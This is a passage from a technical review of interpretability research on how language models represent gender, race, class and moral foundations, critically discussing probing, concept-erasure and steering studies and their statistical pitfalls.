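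The warning is justified, but the overlap is less complete than that phrase suggests. The stereotyped answers lost nearly a third of their probability, while the factual ones lost about an eighth. Some overlap is also inevitable because both tasks end in a choice between the same words. For example, one shared neuron in the last layer of Olmo-7B separates words like *she* and *her* from words like *spokesman* and *handsome*. The model could represent facts and stereotypes separately in earlier layers and still use this neuron for both.

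Each of GKnow's categories tests one type of gender cue, such as a pronoun or an occupation. The phrase "the male nurse" is a better test because the stated gender conflicts with the occupation's stereotype. If silencing some neurons made a model write *she* about "the male nurse" while it still wrote *he* about "the man", those neurons would be involved in overriding the stereotype.

### Vectors built from a model's own answers

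The methods above start from labelled words. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, used a model's own answers instead. They asked eight models to name the gender in a sentence and gave each prompt the score

*s* = *P*(female words) − *P*(male words),

where *P* is the probability that the model's next word comes from a list such as *she*, *woman* and *girl*. Prompts with *s* close to zero served as a neutral reference. Cyberey and colleagues calculated how far the activations for other prompts were from this reference, gave more weight to prompts with more extreme scores, and subtracted the male average from the female one.

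The position of new prompts along the resulting vector correlated with *s* at 0.85 to 0.98. These correlations are high, but the vector was built from *s*, and most of the chosen layers were late ones, where activations are close to becoming output. Removing the vector's component from the activations reduced the typical size of *s* in every model, for example from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing an ordinary difference-in-means vector instead lowered the Llama figure only to 0.60.

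Cyberey and colleagues call this figure the bias score, but about half of the sentences kept words that state a gender, and for those a large *s* is correct. A score of 0.02 over the whole set means that Mistral-Nemo's typical preference for one gender was at most about 0.03 even on this half. The intervention seems to have removed both the model's stereotypes and its ability to report a stated gender, which is the problem that Veloso and Schütze describe.

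The vector did carry over to other meanings of gender. When Qwen-1.8B predicted a named person's job, feminine names fell on the female side of the vector, masculine names on the male side, and gender-neutral names closer to the middle. Removing the component reduced the gap between feminine and masculine names for most of the affected job titles, which included *nurse* and *software engineer*.

On a pronoun-filling task, a prompt's position along the vector still correlated with the model's preference at 0.82. But zero did not mean "neutral" on this task, since most prompts were on the female side, including many where the model preferred *he*. Cyberey and colleagues had to shift the zero point using a third of the new examples before the correction worked well.

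### What probes recover after erasure

In practice, information about gender does not all lie along one direction, so removing a single direction does not reduce every probe to guessing. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) explain in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that linear methods protect only against linear probes, and a nonlinear probe can often still recover the gender.

For example, suppose one number is left after the removal, and it is −2 or 2 for biographies of women and −1 or 1 for biographies of men. Both groups average 0, so the number separates them no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5. But its square is 4 for every woman and 1 for every man, which gives an AUC of 1.

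Simai and colleagues therefore trained a network to remove gender in any form. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a code *z* of 512 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from *z* and the gender label *c*. Training minimises

(error in rebuilding *x* from *z* and *c*) + λ × (statistical dependence between *z* and *c*).

The decoder receives the gender separately, so the code can leave it out without making the reconstruction worse. A larger λ puts more weight on removing gender.

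Simai and colleagues tested the codes on Bias in Bios. In the original activations of BERT, an early language model, a probe could read gender with at least 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.5%. After erasure, accuracy fell to about 56% for gender and 74% for profession. Always guessing "male" would score 53.7% on gender. Three other types of probe recovered gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy after erasure, so the result doesn't depend on one kind of probe. They report the best of five training runs, which probably overstates the method's performance a little.

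The drop in profession accuracy is to be expected. If nine in ten nurses are women, anything that reveals that a person is a nurse also reveals something about their gender. For the same reason, a probe that recovers some gender information after an erasure may be relying on information about profession rather than on a second, hidden representation of gender. Similarly, the debiased word *nurse* was still recognisable by its neighbours.

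In a further experiment, Simai and colleagues altered Llama-2-7B's activations so that the model would continue a biography as if the person had the other gender, then trained new probes to recover the original gender.

| Intervention | Model prefers words of the new gender | Probes recover the original gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.1% |
| Shift one group's average onto the other's | 81.4% | 93.8% |
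| Add a steering vector | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Match both average and spread | 90.2% | 89.1% |
| Decode with the other gender label | 99.2% | 63.3% |

Adding a steering vector usually changed the model's choice of words, but it also made the original gender easier to detect. This is probably because the shift depends on the original gender and leaves a trace that a new probe can find. The decoder left much less of the original gender, but profession accuracy fell from 56.2% to 49.5%.

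These results are compatible with a real gender direction. One direction can predict gender well, and removing it can greatly change a model's answers, while other parts of the activation still contain enough information to work out the gender. The direction is therefore not all that a model has learned about gender, and a successful steering experiment is not evidence that the original information has gone.

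### A ship called "she"

English speakers who call a ship "she" do not think it is a woman. The closest evidence on how models handle such cases comes from languages where every noun has a gender. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) collected about 6,000 nouns each in Spanish and French for inanimate things. They placed the nouns in neutral template sentences and subtracted the average activation for feminine nouns from the average for masculine ones.

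Xiao and Li then removed this direction and checked whether masculine and feminine nouns for things still differed, and whether pairs of words for people, such as *actor* and *actriz*, still did. Averaged over all settings, the removal closed 93% of the gap for things but left 82% of the gap for people. Xiao and Li describe the measurement inconsistently. In one definition, they measure both gaps along the removed direction, which would leave no gap in either case. The scores make sense only if they measured the gaps along another direction, such as the one they define from words associated with men and women.

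On that reading, models keep the grammatical gender of things partly separate from the gender of people. The two probably still overlap, because writers often describe the moon (*luna*, feminine) as soft and the sun (*sol*, masculine) as strong. *Actor* and *actriz* differ in both spelling and the gender of the person they describe, so some of the remaining gap may reflect word endings.

Because English speakers sometimes call a ship "she", the sentences "The captain left port with her crew" and "The ship left port with her crew" can test whether a probe detects women or only feminine pronouns. A probe for pronouns should respond to both sentences, and a probe for women only to the first. Spanish allows a second check, because a writer can call the same vessel *el barco* (masculine) or *la nave* (feminine). If the probe's output changes with the noun, the probe is tracking grammatical gender.

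### A nonbinary person

Most of these methods cannot represent nonbinary people. An and colleagues convert a model's preference for the words *male* and *female* into two probabilities that add up to 1, so every answer is some mixture of the two. Bias in Bios has only two gender labels. GKnow allows a neutral answer (*they* or *person*), but Veloso and Schütze note that their models rarely predict neutral pronouns. Veloso and Schütze, An and colleagues, and Cyberey and colleagues all acknowledge that their work leaves out identities other than male and female.

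Placing nonbinary people halfway along the gender direction would not solve the problem, because people whose gender the text hasn't mentioned, people with ambiguous names, and perhaps objects such as tables should also be near the middle. A single number cannot distinguish someone who is nonbinary from someone whose gender the reader doesn't know.

The same confusion can affect attempts to reduce bias. When Veloso and Schütze silenced 50 neurons in Llama, the share of stereotyped prompts for which the model preferred a neutral answer rose from 0 to 30%. The model became less ready to assign a gender, but this is not evidence that it had a better concept of people who are neither men nor women. To provide that evidence, a probe would have to distinguish "Mary is nonbinary" from "I don't know Mary's gender" in varied wording, without relying on *they*, which fits both.

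### "GPT and Prejudice"

Large models learn from so much text that researchers usually can't tell which passages produced a given association. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) avoided this problem by training a small model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's eight layers and tested the features on 665 short prompts, labelled using a set of eleven concepts. "His wife", for instance, was labelled male, female and marriage.

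To measure how well a feature detected a concept, they ranked the prompts by how strongly the feature responded and calculated average precision. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of prompts that have the concept.

| Concept | Features that detect it best | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 74 | 0.309 |
| Society | 77 | 0.309 |
| Female | 121 | 0.304 |
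| Marriage | 80 | 0.274 |
| Family | 77 | 0.274 |
| Wealth | 22 | 0.216 |

Duty, love and emotion had fewer and weaker detectors, and scandal had only one. The six clearest features were all for *male*, and the top one had an average precision of 0.74. There were more features for *female*, but they usually responded to other concepts too. Mahran and Simbeck speculate that novels written from a woman's viewpoint treat men as objects of description.

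The gendered categories had clearer detectors than marriage, family or duty, but there may be simpler explanations than gender being a sharper concept. A few very common words, such as *he* and *his*, mark gender in almost every sentence, while duty has no such markers. Average precision also rises with the number of prompts that carry a label, so a fair comparison needs the score expected by chance for each concept. The average for society, a much vaguer notion, was as high as for gender.

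Other features linked marriage strongly to society and wealth but only weakly to love, which fits how these novels often treat marriage. The model learned these associations even though its longer passages drift and contradict themselves. A model can therefore learn to associate marriage with wealth from a small amount of text while showing little sign of understanding what a marriage is. The associations are much stronger evidence of what ten novelists wrote than of the model representing marriage as an institution.

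### Warmth and competence

Psychologists often describe stereotypes with two dimensions, warmth (friendliness and moral character) and competence (ability and assertiveness). According to *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), people tend to feel contempt for groups they see as low on both, and such groups are more often the target of harm. The paper applies the two dimensions to what models write about sexual and gender minorities.

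Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, argue that studying a stereotype requires asking how much of it concerns a dimension such as warmth, as well as whether the group is seen as high or low on that dimension. For example, Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and competent, but when asked to describe them freely, they mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors.

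Nicolas and Caliskan tested this on two models. They asked ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) to list characteristics culturally associated with many social groups. For SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, they looked up the words whose vectors were closest to each group's. In both models, a group's level on a dimension such as warmth accounted for only 3% to 6% of the variation in how much of its stereotype concerned that dimension. In ChatGPT's lists, blue-collar and white-collar workers did not differ significantly in how competent they appeared, but far more of the words for white-collar workers were about competence (a difference of 3.57 standard deviations). Men and women are a less convincing example, because Nicolas and Caliskan treat them as similar in warmth even though the difference was a full standard deviation and only just missed statistical significance.

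The prompt asked ChatGPT what people say about a group. A model could answer that well while representing the group itself poorly, just as a person can know the stereotype of goths without being able to recognise a goth. SBERT's vectors are internal, but they also reflect which words appear in similar contexts. Its stereotypes matched those of human participants less closely than ChatGPT's did.

Some patterns also changed when Nicolas and Caliskan used typical Hispanic, Asian and White surnames instead of the names of the groups. A surname may have associations with particular people or places that the word *Hispanic* does not, so a direction built from surnames could miss part of what a model associates with the group.

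### Class, nationality and race

Class was a central theme of the novels in Mahran and Simbeck's corpus, but it was at the edge of their model's network of concepts. They caution that short prompts capture class poorly. One word can convey *male*, but class shows in income, education, accent and manners, which don't always go together. A bankrupt aristocrat and a wealthy plumber would be useful test cases for class, as the male nurse is for gender.

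Nationality is partly a legal status, so a model's associations with a nationality can differ from who legally holds it. An and colleagues report that researchers commonly use first names as a proxy for nationality, but they could not find enough data to do so themselves. Names would be a poor guide to legal status, since a person called Giulia may be a citizen of Argentina, Italy or both. A probe trained on names would be more likely to learn where a name is common than which citizenship a person holds.

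*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) describes a linear probe for race and ethnicity that reads the average activation in a late layer and learns a separate direction for each group. Unlike the usual gender direction, this method does not force all groups onto one line, but the directions it learns still depend on the cues in the training examples.

Simai and colleagues also erased "race" from activations for tweets, but the labels were based on whether a tweet resembles African-American English or standard American English. Many Black Americans write standard English, and those tweets would be labeled as standard English. After erasure, probes recovered the dialect with 52.9% to 57.3% accuracy on one of the two sets of tweets, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that a model's information about dialect can mostly be removed, but it tells us very little about how the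 model represents race.

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a model has a general representation of race. The researchers found a subspace (a set of several directions) associated with race in a model deciding on university admissions. They then gave all applicants in a batch the same average value in that subspace:

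*h*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ − *Ph*ᵢ + (*Ph*₁ + … + *Ph*ₙ)/*n*,

where *Ph*ᵢ is the part of applicant *i*'s activation that lies in the subspace. Applicants could still differ in every other respect. This reduced racial bias much more effectively than changing the prompt's instructions did.

The subspace found with admissions prompts also worked for hiring decisions, which suggests that it captured more than the vocabulary of one task. But the method could fail when the researchers reworded the admissions prompt or stated the applicants' race. Stating the race should have been the easiest case if the subspace represented race in general. This failure suggests that the model processes a stated race at least partly through other directions, though a stated race may also affect the decision at a layer or word that the intervention did not change.

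## Moral categories

No official body or record determines what is fair. An admissions officer who marks applicants down for their race treats them unfairly, even if the university's rules allow it. Researchers who look for moral concepts inside a model must therefore first decide what those concepts are. Much of this work uses the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty sometimes added. For example, mocking a disabled stranger violates care, cheating at cards violates fairness, and desecrating a grave violates sanctity. *Authority* here means respect for legitimate leaders and traditions, rather than the rank of a particular speaker.

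The theory also sorts the foundations into two sets: individualizing foundations (care, fairness and liberty), which protect individuals, and binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity), which tie people into groups. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) reports survey data from 1,282 Norwegians that fit this division. Scores for care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and scores for the three binding foundations correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two sets were 0.08 to 0.37. Other societies do not always show the same division.

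### One moral concept or several

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue instead that moral judgments are based largely on perceived harm. Under their theory of dyadic morality, people condemn a seemingly harmless act, such as burning a flag in private, because they see a victim in it. The two theories suggest different arrangements of directions inside a model.

| What moral concepts in a model have in common | Cosine similarity between foundation directions |
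|---|---|
| Harm, and they differ in little else | close to 1 for every pair |
| Something moral, plus a further concern within each group | well below 1, and higher within groups than between them |
| Nothing | close to 0 for every pair |

Neither theory is about the geometry of language models, so both predictions need an extra assumption. The Norwegian correlations mean that people who care more than average about loyalty also tend to care more about authority. That could be true even if texts about loyalty and texts about authority had little in common. Schein and Gray's theory concerns what makes people condemn an act, and someone could see treason and blasphemy as different topics while condemning both as harmful. Finding separate directions would therefore not refute the harm theory, nor would failing to find two groups refute Moral Foundations Theory.

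### Vignettes and Reddit posts

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five foundations in seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They started from published one-sentence vignettes, such as one about a girl laughing at a student who has forgotten her lines, and had another model write more in the same style. This gave over 200 vignettes per foundation and about as many describing mere breaches of convention. They computed each foundation's direction as the difference in means between its vignettes and the breaches of convention.

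Yu and colleagues then examined naturally occurring text, using Reddit posts that human annotators had confidently assigned to a single moral foundation. They checked whether posts about loyalty, for example, scored higher along the loyalty direction than a non-moral baseline did.

This was true of all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, so the directions do not depend on instruction tuning. But the separation was often weak. Every AUC was above 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5, and the median AUC for each foundation ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority.

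Even these figures come from the best layer for each combination, which Yu and colleagues chose using the same posts. They considered only layers where the moral posts scored higher than the baseline. The moral posts scored lower at many layers, including 33% of those in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the foundations. Repeating the layer selection with shuffled labels would show how much of an AUC of 0.56 could come from the selection alone.

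Yu and colleagues present the 35 results as evidence of "naturally arising moral pluralism". But each of the five directions would separate moral posts from the baseline even if all five were copies of a single direction for moral content, so showing that a model distinguishes the foundations requires comparing them with each other.

Instruction tuning had different effects in different model families. It increased the separation of care posts by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and of sanctity posts by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but reduced the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. Llama-3.1-70B changed by at most 0.14. Yu and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions at the base model's best layer, which puts the tuned version at a disadvantage and probably exaggerates the decline in Qwen. However, even at their own best layers, the tuned Qwen2.5 models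 mostly did not exceed the base models' peak separation, and separation increased in Llama and Mistral despite the disadvantage. Tuning also made the directions more consistent in both Llama models, reducing the share of layers with the wrong order from 33% to 4% in the 8B model and from 25% to 3% in the 70B model.

Yu and colleagues looked for the sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction to find out what the directions consist of. Some have clear moral content, such as a care feature in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to accounts of extreme suffering. Others seem to represent topics. One authority feature responds to titles such as *assistant professor*, and the sample text for a sanctity feature is about how the body breaks down drugs. The paper cites one feature as an example of emotional distress, but its table lists the same feature as an authority feature for organisational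 management. A direction made up of such features could separate moral text from other text largely by subject matter.

### Six probes with something in common

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how the directions for different moral foundations relate to one another, mainly in the small base model OLMo-2 1B. For each of six foundations, including liberty, the study used 40 moral sentences written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. It then trained a linear probe to distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones and used the probe's weights as the direction for that foundation.

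In the layers where the directions were stable, their average cosine similarity was about 0.26. To see what this means, suppose that each direction combines a component *m* that all six share with a component *u*ₖ of its own:

*w*ₖ = √*c* *m* + √(1 − *c*) *u*ₖ,

where *m* and the six *u*ₖ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity between any two directions is then exactly *c*. On this simplified picture, 26% of each direction's squared length is common to all the foundations and 74% is specific to one. The model has neither a single moral direction nor six unrelated ones.

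Probes might overlap only because they all compare some marked kind of text with plain text. Reblitz-Richardson checked for this with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic.

| Six probes | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Non-moral concepts, each with its own neutral twins | 0.013 |
| Moral foundations, each with its own neutral twins | 0.26 |
| Non-moral concepts, all with the same 40 neutral sentences | 0.53 |

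Simple algebra explains the last row. Let *a*₁ to *a*₆ be the average activations for six kinds of text and *n* the average for the neutral pool, all perpendicular to one another and of length 1. The dot product of *a*₁ − *n* and *a*₂ − *n* is *n*·*n* = 1, and each difference has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. Subtracting the same *n* makes the directions for two unrelated kinds of text look related. Yu and colleagues' main directions all use the same breaches of convention as the subtracted baseline, so any overlap between those directions would be hard to interpret.

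The matched twins avoid this problem, but the non-moral concepts are still a poor match because they are unrelated to each other. Tense has nothing to do with topic, whereas care and loyalty are both moral concerns. Six emotions or six sports would probably also overlap more than six unrelated concepts do. The difference between 0.26 and 0.013 therefore shows that the foundations share something, but not that they share more than the members of any other family of concepts.

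The size of the overlap also depends on the method. In the first layer, directions computed as differences in means had an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the probes' weights.

The choice of sentences matters even more. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 of the published vignettes, five per foundation. The care directions from the vignettes and from the generated sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.19. For the other foundations, the similarity ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Directions for different foundations within the generated set were more similar to one another, averaging about 0.41 by the same method. Averages over five vignettes are noisy, which lowers the similarity, but these results give little reason to assume that a model has a single care direction.

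Reblitz-Richardson also followed OLMo-2 1B through early training.

| Training step | Mean cosine similarity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96–0.98 |

The overlap formed within a few thousand steps and then slowly shrank while accuracy stayed level. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model lays out its moral concepts early and refines them later. The slow decline fits this account, but the early rise is harder to interpret. A probe that does no better than chance points in a nearly arbitrary direction, and arbitrary directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost perpendicular whatever the model has learned.

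### Generated sentences and natural posts

Reblitz-Richardson's probes reached 100% accuracy for every foundation in at least one layer, whereas Yu and colleagues' directions had median AUCs of 0.56 to 0.61 on Reddit posts. The models and measures differ, but much of this gap probably comes from the text. Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of generated sentences, in which one sentence clearly expresses a foundation and the other leaves it out. A Reddit post may be sarcastic or touch on several concerns, and it may make its moral point long before the last word, where Yu and colleagues read the activation. Yu and colleagues also derived their directions from vignettes and tested them on posts, while Reblitz-Richardson's training and test sentences came from the same source. Each foundation had only 16 test sentences, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 79%.

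The probes were already at least 94% accurate in the first layer, where the model has combined little of the context, so they may rely heavily on individual words. Reblitz-Richardson screened the sentences for keywords, but related words can remain after such a screen, as they did in the emotion stories that Barenholtz classified with static word vectors.

Reblitz-Richardson found that the probes scored only 61% in the 1B model and 54% in the 7B model on short narratives about moral dilemmas. The directions still ranked a moral narrative above its neutral counterpart more than 90% of the time, so the low scores came mainly from cut-offs that didn't transfer to the narratives. Bad cut-offs can't explain the weak AUC results on Reddit, however, because AUC depends only on the ranking.

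The dilemmas set two foundations against each other, as when a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe for each of the 15 pairs of foundations to find a dilemma direction. On average, the plane through the two relevant foundation directions accounted for 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length, compared with 4% for planes through two other foundation directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself", but the other 88% could reflect many things, including narrative style. The dilemma directions clustered apart from the foundation directions, and this gap closed when Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each dilemma direction that is a combination of foundation directions.

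### Whether the two groups appear

Neither study found the individualizing and binding groups. Reblitz-Richardson's test could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the *p*-value would be 0.10 even if the theory's split fitted best. The actual values were 0.40 to 0.80. The effect size is more informative than the test. In layer 7, the average cosine similarity was 0.265 within the two groups and 0.260 between them, so there was almost no grouping to detect.

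Yu and colleagues compared pairs of foundations by measuring how well a direction from one foundation to the other separates the Reddit posts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the posts about sanctity and authority were 0.82 standard deviations apart, but those about loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. These results resemble Reblitz-Richardson's layer 7 results, although the two studies used different models and texts.

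| | Yu and colleagues, 14 models | Reblitz-Richardson, OLMo-2 1B, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | close together in all 14 | most similar pair (0.33) |
| Fairness | nearer to authority than to care in 12 | more similar to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26) |
| Sanctity | far from the other four in 12 | second-lowest average similarity to the others (0.24) |
| Care | relatively isolated | lowest average similarity to the others (0.23) |

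The theory groups fairness with care, and sanctity with loyalty and authority, so neither set of results matches its groups. However, the differences in the last column are small, and other layers give different results. Reblitz-Richardson emphasises that care and sanctity fell into the same cluster in 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. They might also be clustered together because neither resembles the rest and a clustering method has to assign every category to a cluster.

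Yu and colleagues suggest that fairness, loyalty and authority lie close together because training rewards compliance. But loyalty and authority were also close in all seven base models, so instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation. A simpler possibility is that cheating, betrayal and disobedience all involve rules and institutions, while cruelty and defilement more often involve bodies.

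### Directions built from a theory's categories

Both studies built their directions from the theory's own categories, so finding a direction for each category cannot confirm the theory. If a researcher sorted misdeeds by where they happen (at home, at school, at work, in the street and online), five probes would very likely find five distinct directions, but that would not show that morality has five parts.

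Reblitz-Richardson also ran a test that does not assume the theory, grouping the activations for moral sentences without using the labels. The groups barely matched the foundations, with an adjusted mutual information of at most 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The foundations are therefore not the main way these sentences differ inside the model. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because subject matter and wording usually account for most of the variation between sentences.

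Comparing rival lists would be a better test. The theory of morality as cooperation, for example, has seven domains instead of five or six foundations. If directions built from one list predicted people's judgments of new cases better than directions built from another, that would be a reason to prefer the first list. Yu and colleagues conclude that their results support pluralist theories of morality. In an appendix, however, they caution against reading the relations between foundations as a direct test of Moral Foundations Theory, and their evidence supports only this more modest position.

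### Moral, or merely good and bad

The foundation directions might share something moral, or they might share only the more general difference between good and bad. Toothache and earthquakes, for example, are bad but not morally wrong. This general difference pervades the meanings of words. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and colleagues had people rate words on scales such as soft–hard and fast–slow, and found that three dimensions captured most of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

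In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for the dimensions of evaluation, potency and activity in the vectors that models assign to words before processing any context. They built directions for 28 scales from pairs of opposites, such as *kind* and *cruel*, and placed 301 words along them. In the Gemma-3 models, three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation. The first was clearly evaluation and the third was roughly activity. The second was less like potency than like what they call vibrancy, which runs from words like *plain* to words like *spicy*.

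*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) found something similar in the middle layers, using 360 words and 32 scales. Three components accounted for over 45% of the variance among the scale directions in Llama-3.2-3B and over 33% in Llama-3.1-70B, compared with about 9% expected for unrelated directions. The first component matched evaluation in both people and models, while the second and third matched less well. Steering a word along one scale also changed the model's ratings of it on other scales, in proportion to the cosine similarity between them. For instance, steering *piano* towards *beautiful* should also make the model more likely to rate it as soft. Similarly, steering along a moral direction with a large evaluative component should also change nonmoral judgments.

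Yu and colleagues checked their vignettes with VADER, a program that scores the emotional tone of text from its words, and found no consistent negative tone. But VADER seems to miss what is bad about these scenes. People generally rated samples of the vignettes as wrong. Yet the care vignettes, many of which show people mocking strangers, averaged −0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, a nearly neutral score. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared component could be emotional rather than moral. The 0.013 figure does not settle this, because it compares the sentiment probe in the non-moral set only with probes for things like tense and topic, not with the moral directions.

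In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested more directly whether models distinguish different kinds of good. They wrote 17 sentences about good and bad deeds, such as "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life", and added grammatical errors to make four versions of each. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but in Qwen2.5-7B the correlation was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model rated a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 and a sentence about paying for clean water 9.29. Many open models made this mistake, but the closed models did not.

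Cho and colleagues also put cheap or expensive objects in the background, such as a watch on the nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and at only 0.24 with the object's price. Some closed models showed a weaker effect. However, the study did not ask people to rate economic value, and some of them might also have thought about the deed instead of the watch. The grammar results are therefore better evidence of confusion.

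The confusion is mostly in one direction, with morality affecting judgments of grammar. Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings closely tracked people's (a correlation of 0.97) and were unaffected by grammar. Its activations showed the same asymmetry. At the layer where grammar and moral scores were most strongly correlated (0.75), a sentence's score along the grammar direction depended on both grammar and morality, while its score along the moral direction depended only on morality. If the model had only one direction for goodness, bad grammar should have lowered the moral scores too.

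A modest overlap could produce this pattern if moral differences are much larger than grammatical ones. For example, if the moral and grammar directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and sentences vary by 10 units along the moral direction and 1 unit along the grammar direction, then morality contributes 3 units of variation to the grammar score, more than grammar itself does. Grammar contributes only 0.3 units to the moral score. Cho and colleagues chose extreme deeds, which makes such an imbalance likely. They also found that reversing the moral component of the activations while the models gave their ratings repaired the confusion, which suggests that the moral direction helps cause it.

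So at least some models have a moral direction that represents more than general approval, though it also affects other kinds of evaluation. But Cho and colleagues contrast good deeds with bad ones, whereas Reblitz-Richardson's six probes contrast moral with neutral text. The result therefore does not show that the component those six probes share is moral. A probe for moral content should respond to a man burning down a village but not to a flood destroying one, because although both events are terrible, only the man does wrong.

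### Harm as a represented concept

*HARC* (2026) reports that harm and the tendency to refuse correspond to different directions in certain layers of models from five families. A model can therefore represent something as harmful without being about to refuse. A tendency to refuse is easy to mistake for a representation of harm because instruction-tuned models learn to refuse harmful requests.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that, in all but one layer of a model, a single dimension accounts for at least 95% of the variance among probes for different kinds of harm. The pattern was weaker in a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The corresponding figure for Reblitz-Richardson's six moral foundations was about 38%. Kinds of harm thus seem to have far more in common inside these models than moral foundations do, although if the harm probes share harmless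 examples, that may explain part of their overlap.

The probes covered only kinds of harm, so this is not evidence that all morality reduces to harm. The harm theory would gain more support if the directions for betrayal and defilement also lay close to the harm direction. Reblitz-Richardson found the opposite pattern in layer 7, where the direction for care, the foundation concerned with harm, had the lowest average similarity to the other five. A defender of the theory could reply that the harm people perceive in a betrayal need not resemble the suffering that care sentences describe.

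### Steering moral answers

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the foundation directions affect models' answers. They steered each model along each direction while it answered a standard moral questionnaire, and looked for a layer where the score for that foundation rose nearly linearly with steering strength. They found such a layer for 68 of 70 model-foundation pairs. Within the range of steering strengths they used, scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

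The count of 68 is less impressive than it sounds, because a random direction might also raise the care score at some layers. Small changes to an activation usually have roughly proportional effects, and Yu and colleagues could choose among dozens of layers. The result therefore needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. The count also doesn't show whether steering along the care direction changes care more than it changes loyalty. Both failures came from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B, which scored 26% on the four-option knowledge test before any steering. Guessing would give 25%, so the method of reading its answers evidently did not work.

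In a further test, Yu and colleagues steered the models from authority towards care and gave them a different questionnaire, about personal values. They predicted that values such as benevolence would rise and values such as conformity would fall. The answers moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases, which is better than chance, though several of the values overlap. They also predicted that the models would describe themselves as more liberal, but only 4 of the 14 did.

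Andersen and Dichas's experiments with the Norwegian version of an older questionnaire show that such scores can be misleading. Only three of the six models passed an attention check with two control questions that had obvious answers. The other three had average scores close to those of Norwegians because they gave flat or middling answers regardless of the question.

Telling the three attentive models to answer as a person with individualizing or binding values changed their scores by a combined 20 to 33 points, on scales from 6 to 36. Asking them to answer as a typical Norwegian survey respondent reduced the distance between their scores and the Norwegian average by 44% to 77%. The description of this respondent included no survey results, but it called the person's moral outlook moderate, which by itself would pull extreme scores towards the middle.

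Steering the activations worked much worse. Andersen and Dichas computed each direction from a single pair of sentences and added it at layer 15 in every model. When steered from betrayal toward loyalty, the two attentive Qwen models gave almost the same score for all five foundations. In Gemma 4, loyalty rose by 5.7 points, but authority rose by 8.4 and sanctity by 5.9, while care and fairness each fell by almost 8. The researchers take the joint rise to mean that the binding foundations are not separable at this layer. A simpler explanation is that steering moved all five scores closer together, since they ended up between 26.9 and 30.6.

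Yu and colleagues averaged over 200 vignettes per foundation and searched every layer, which may be why their steering was more orderly. The human data in the Norwegian study can't settle how models group the foundations either. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, so their answers can't be used to test whether loyalty and authority scores rise and fall together, as they do among people. Comparing average profiles can't replace that test. When Andersen and Dichas steered Gemma 4 towards betrayal, its loyalty score rose slightly instead of falling, and its flattened profile came closer to the Norwegian average than the unsteered one had been.

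## Whether different models share the same structure

Loyalty and authority lay close together in all 14 models that Yu and colleagues tested. When separately trained models arrange concepts similarly, the cause is probably something they share, such as their training text or design, rather than an accident of one training run. But models can be similar in several ways, and evidence of one similarity is often not evidence of another.

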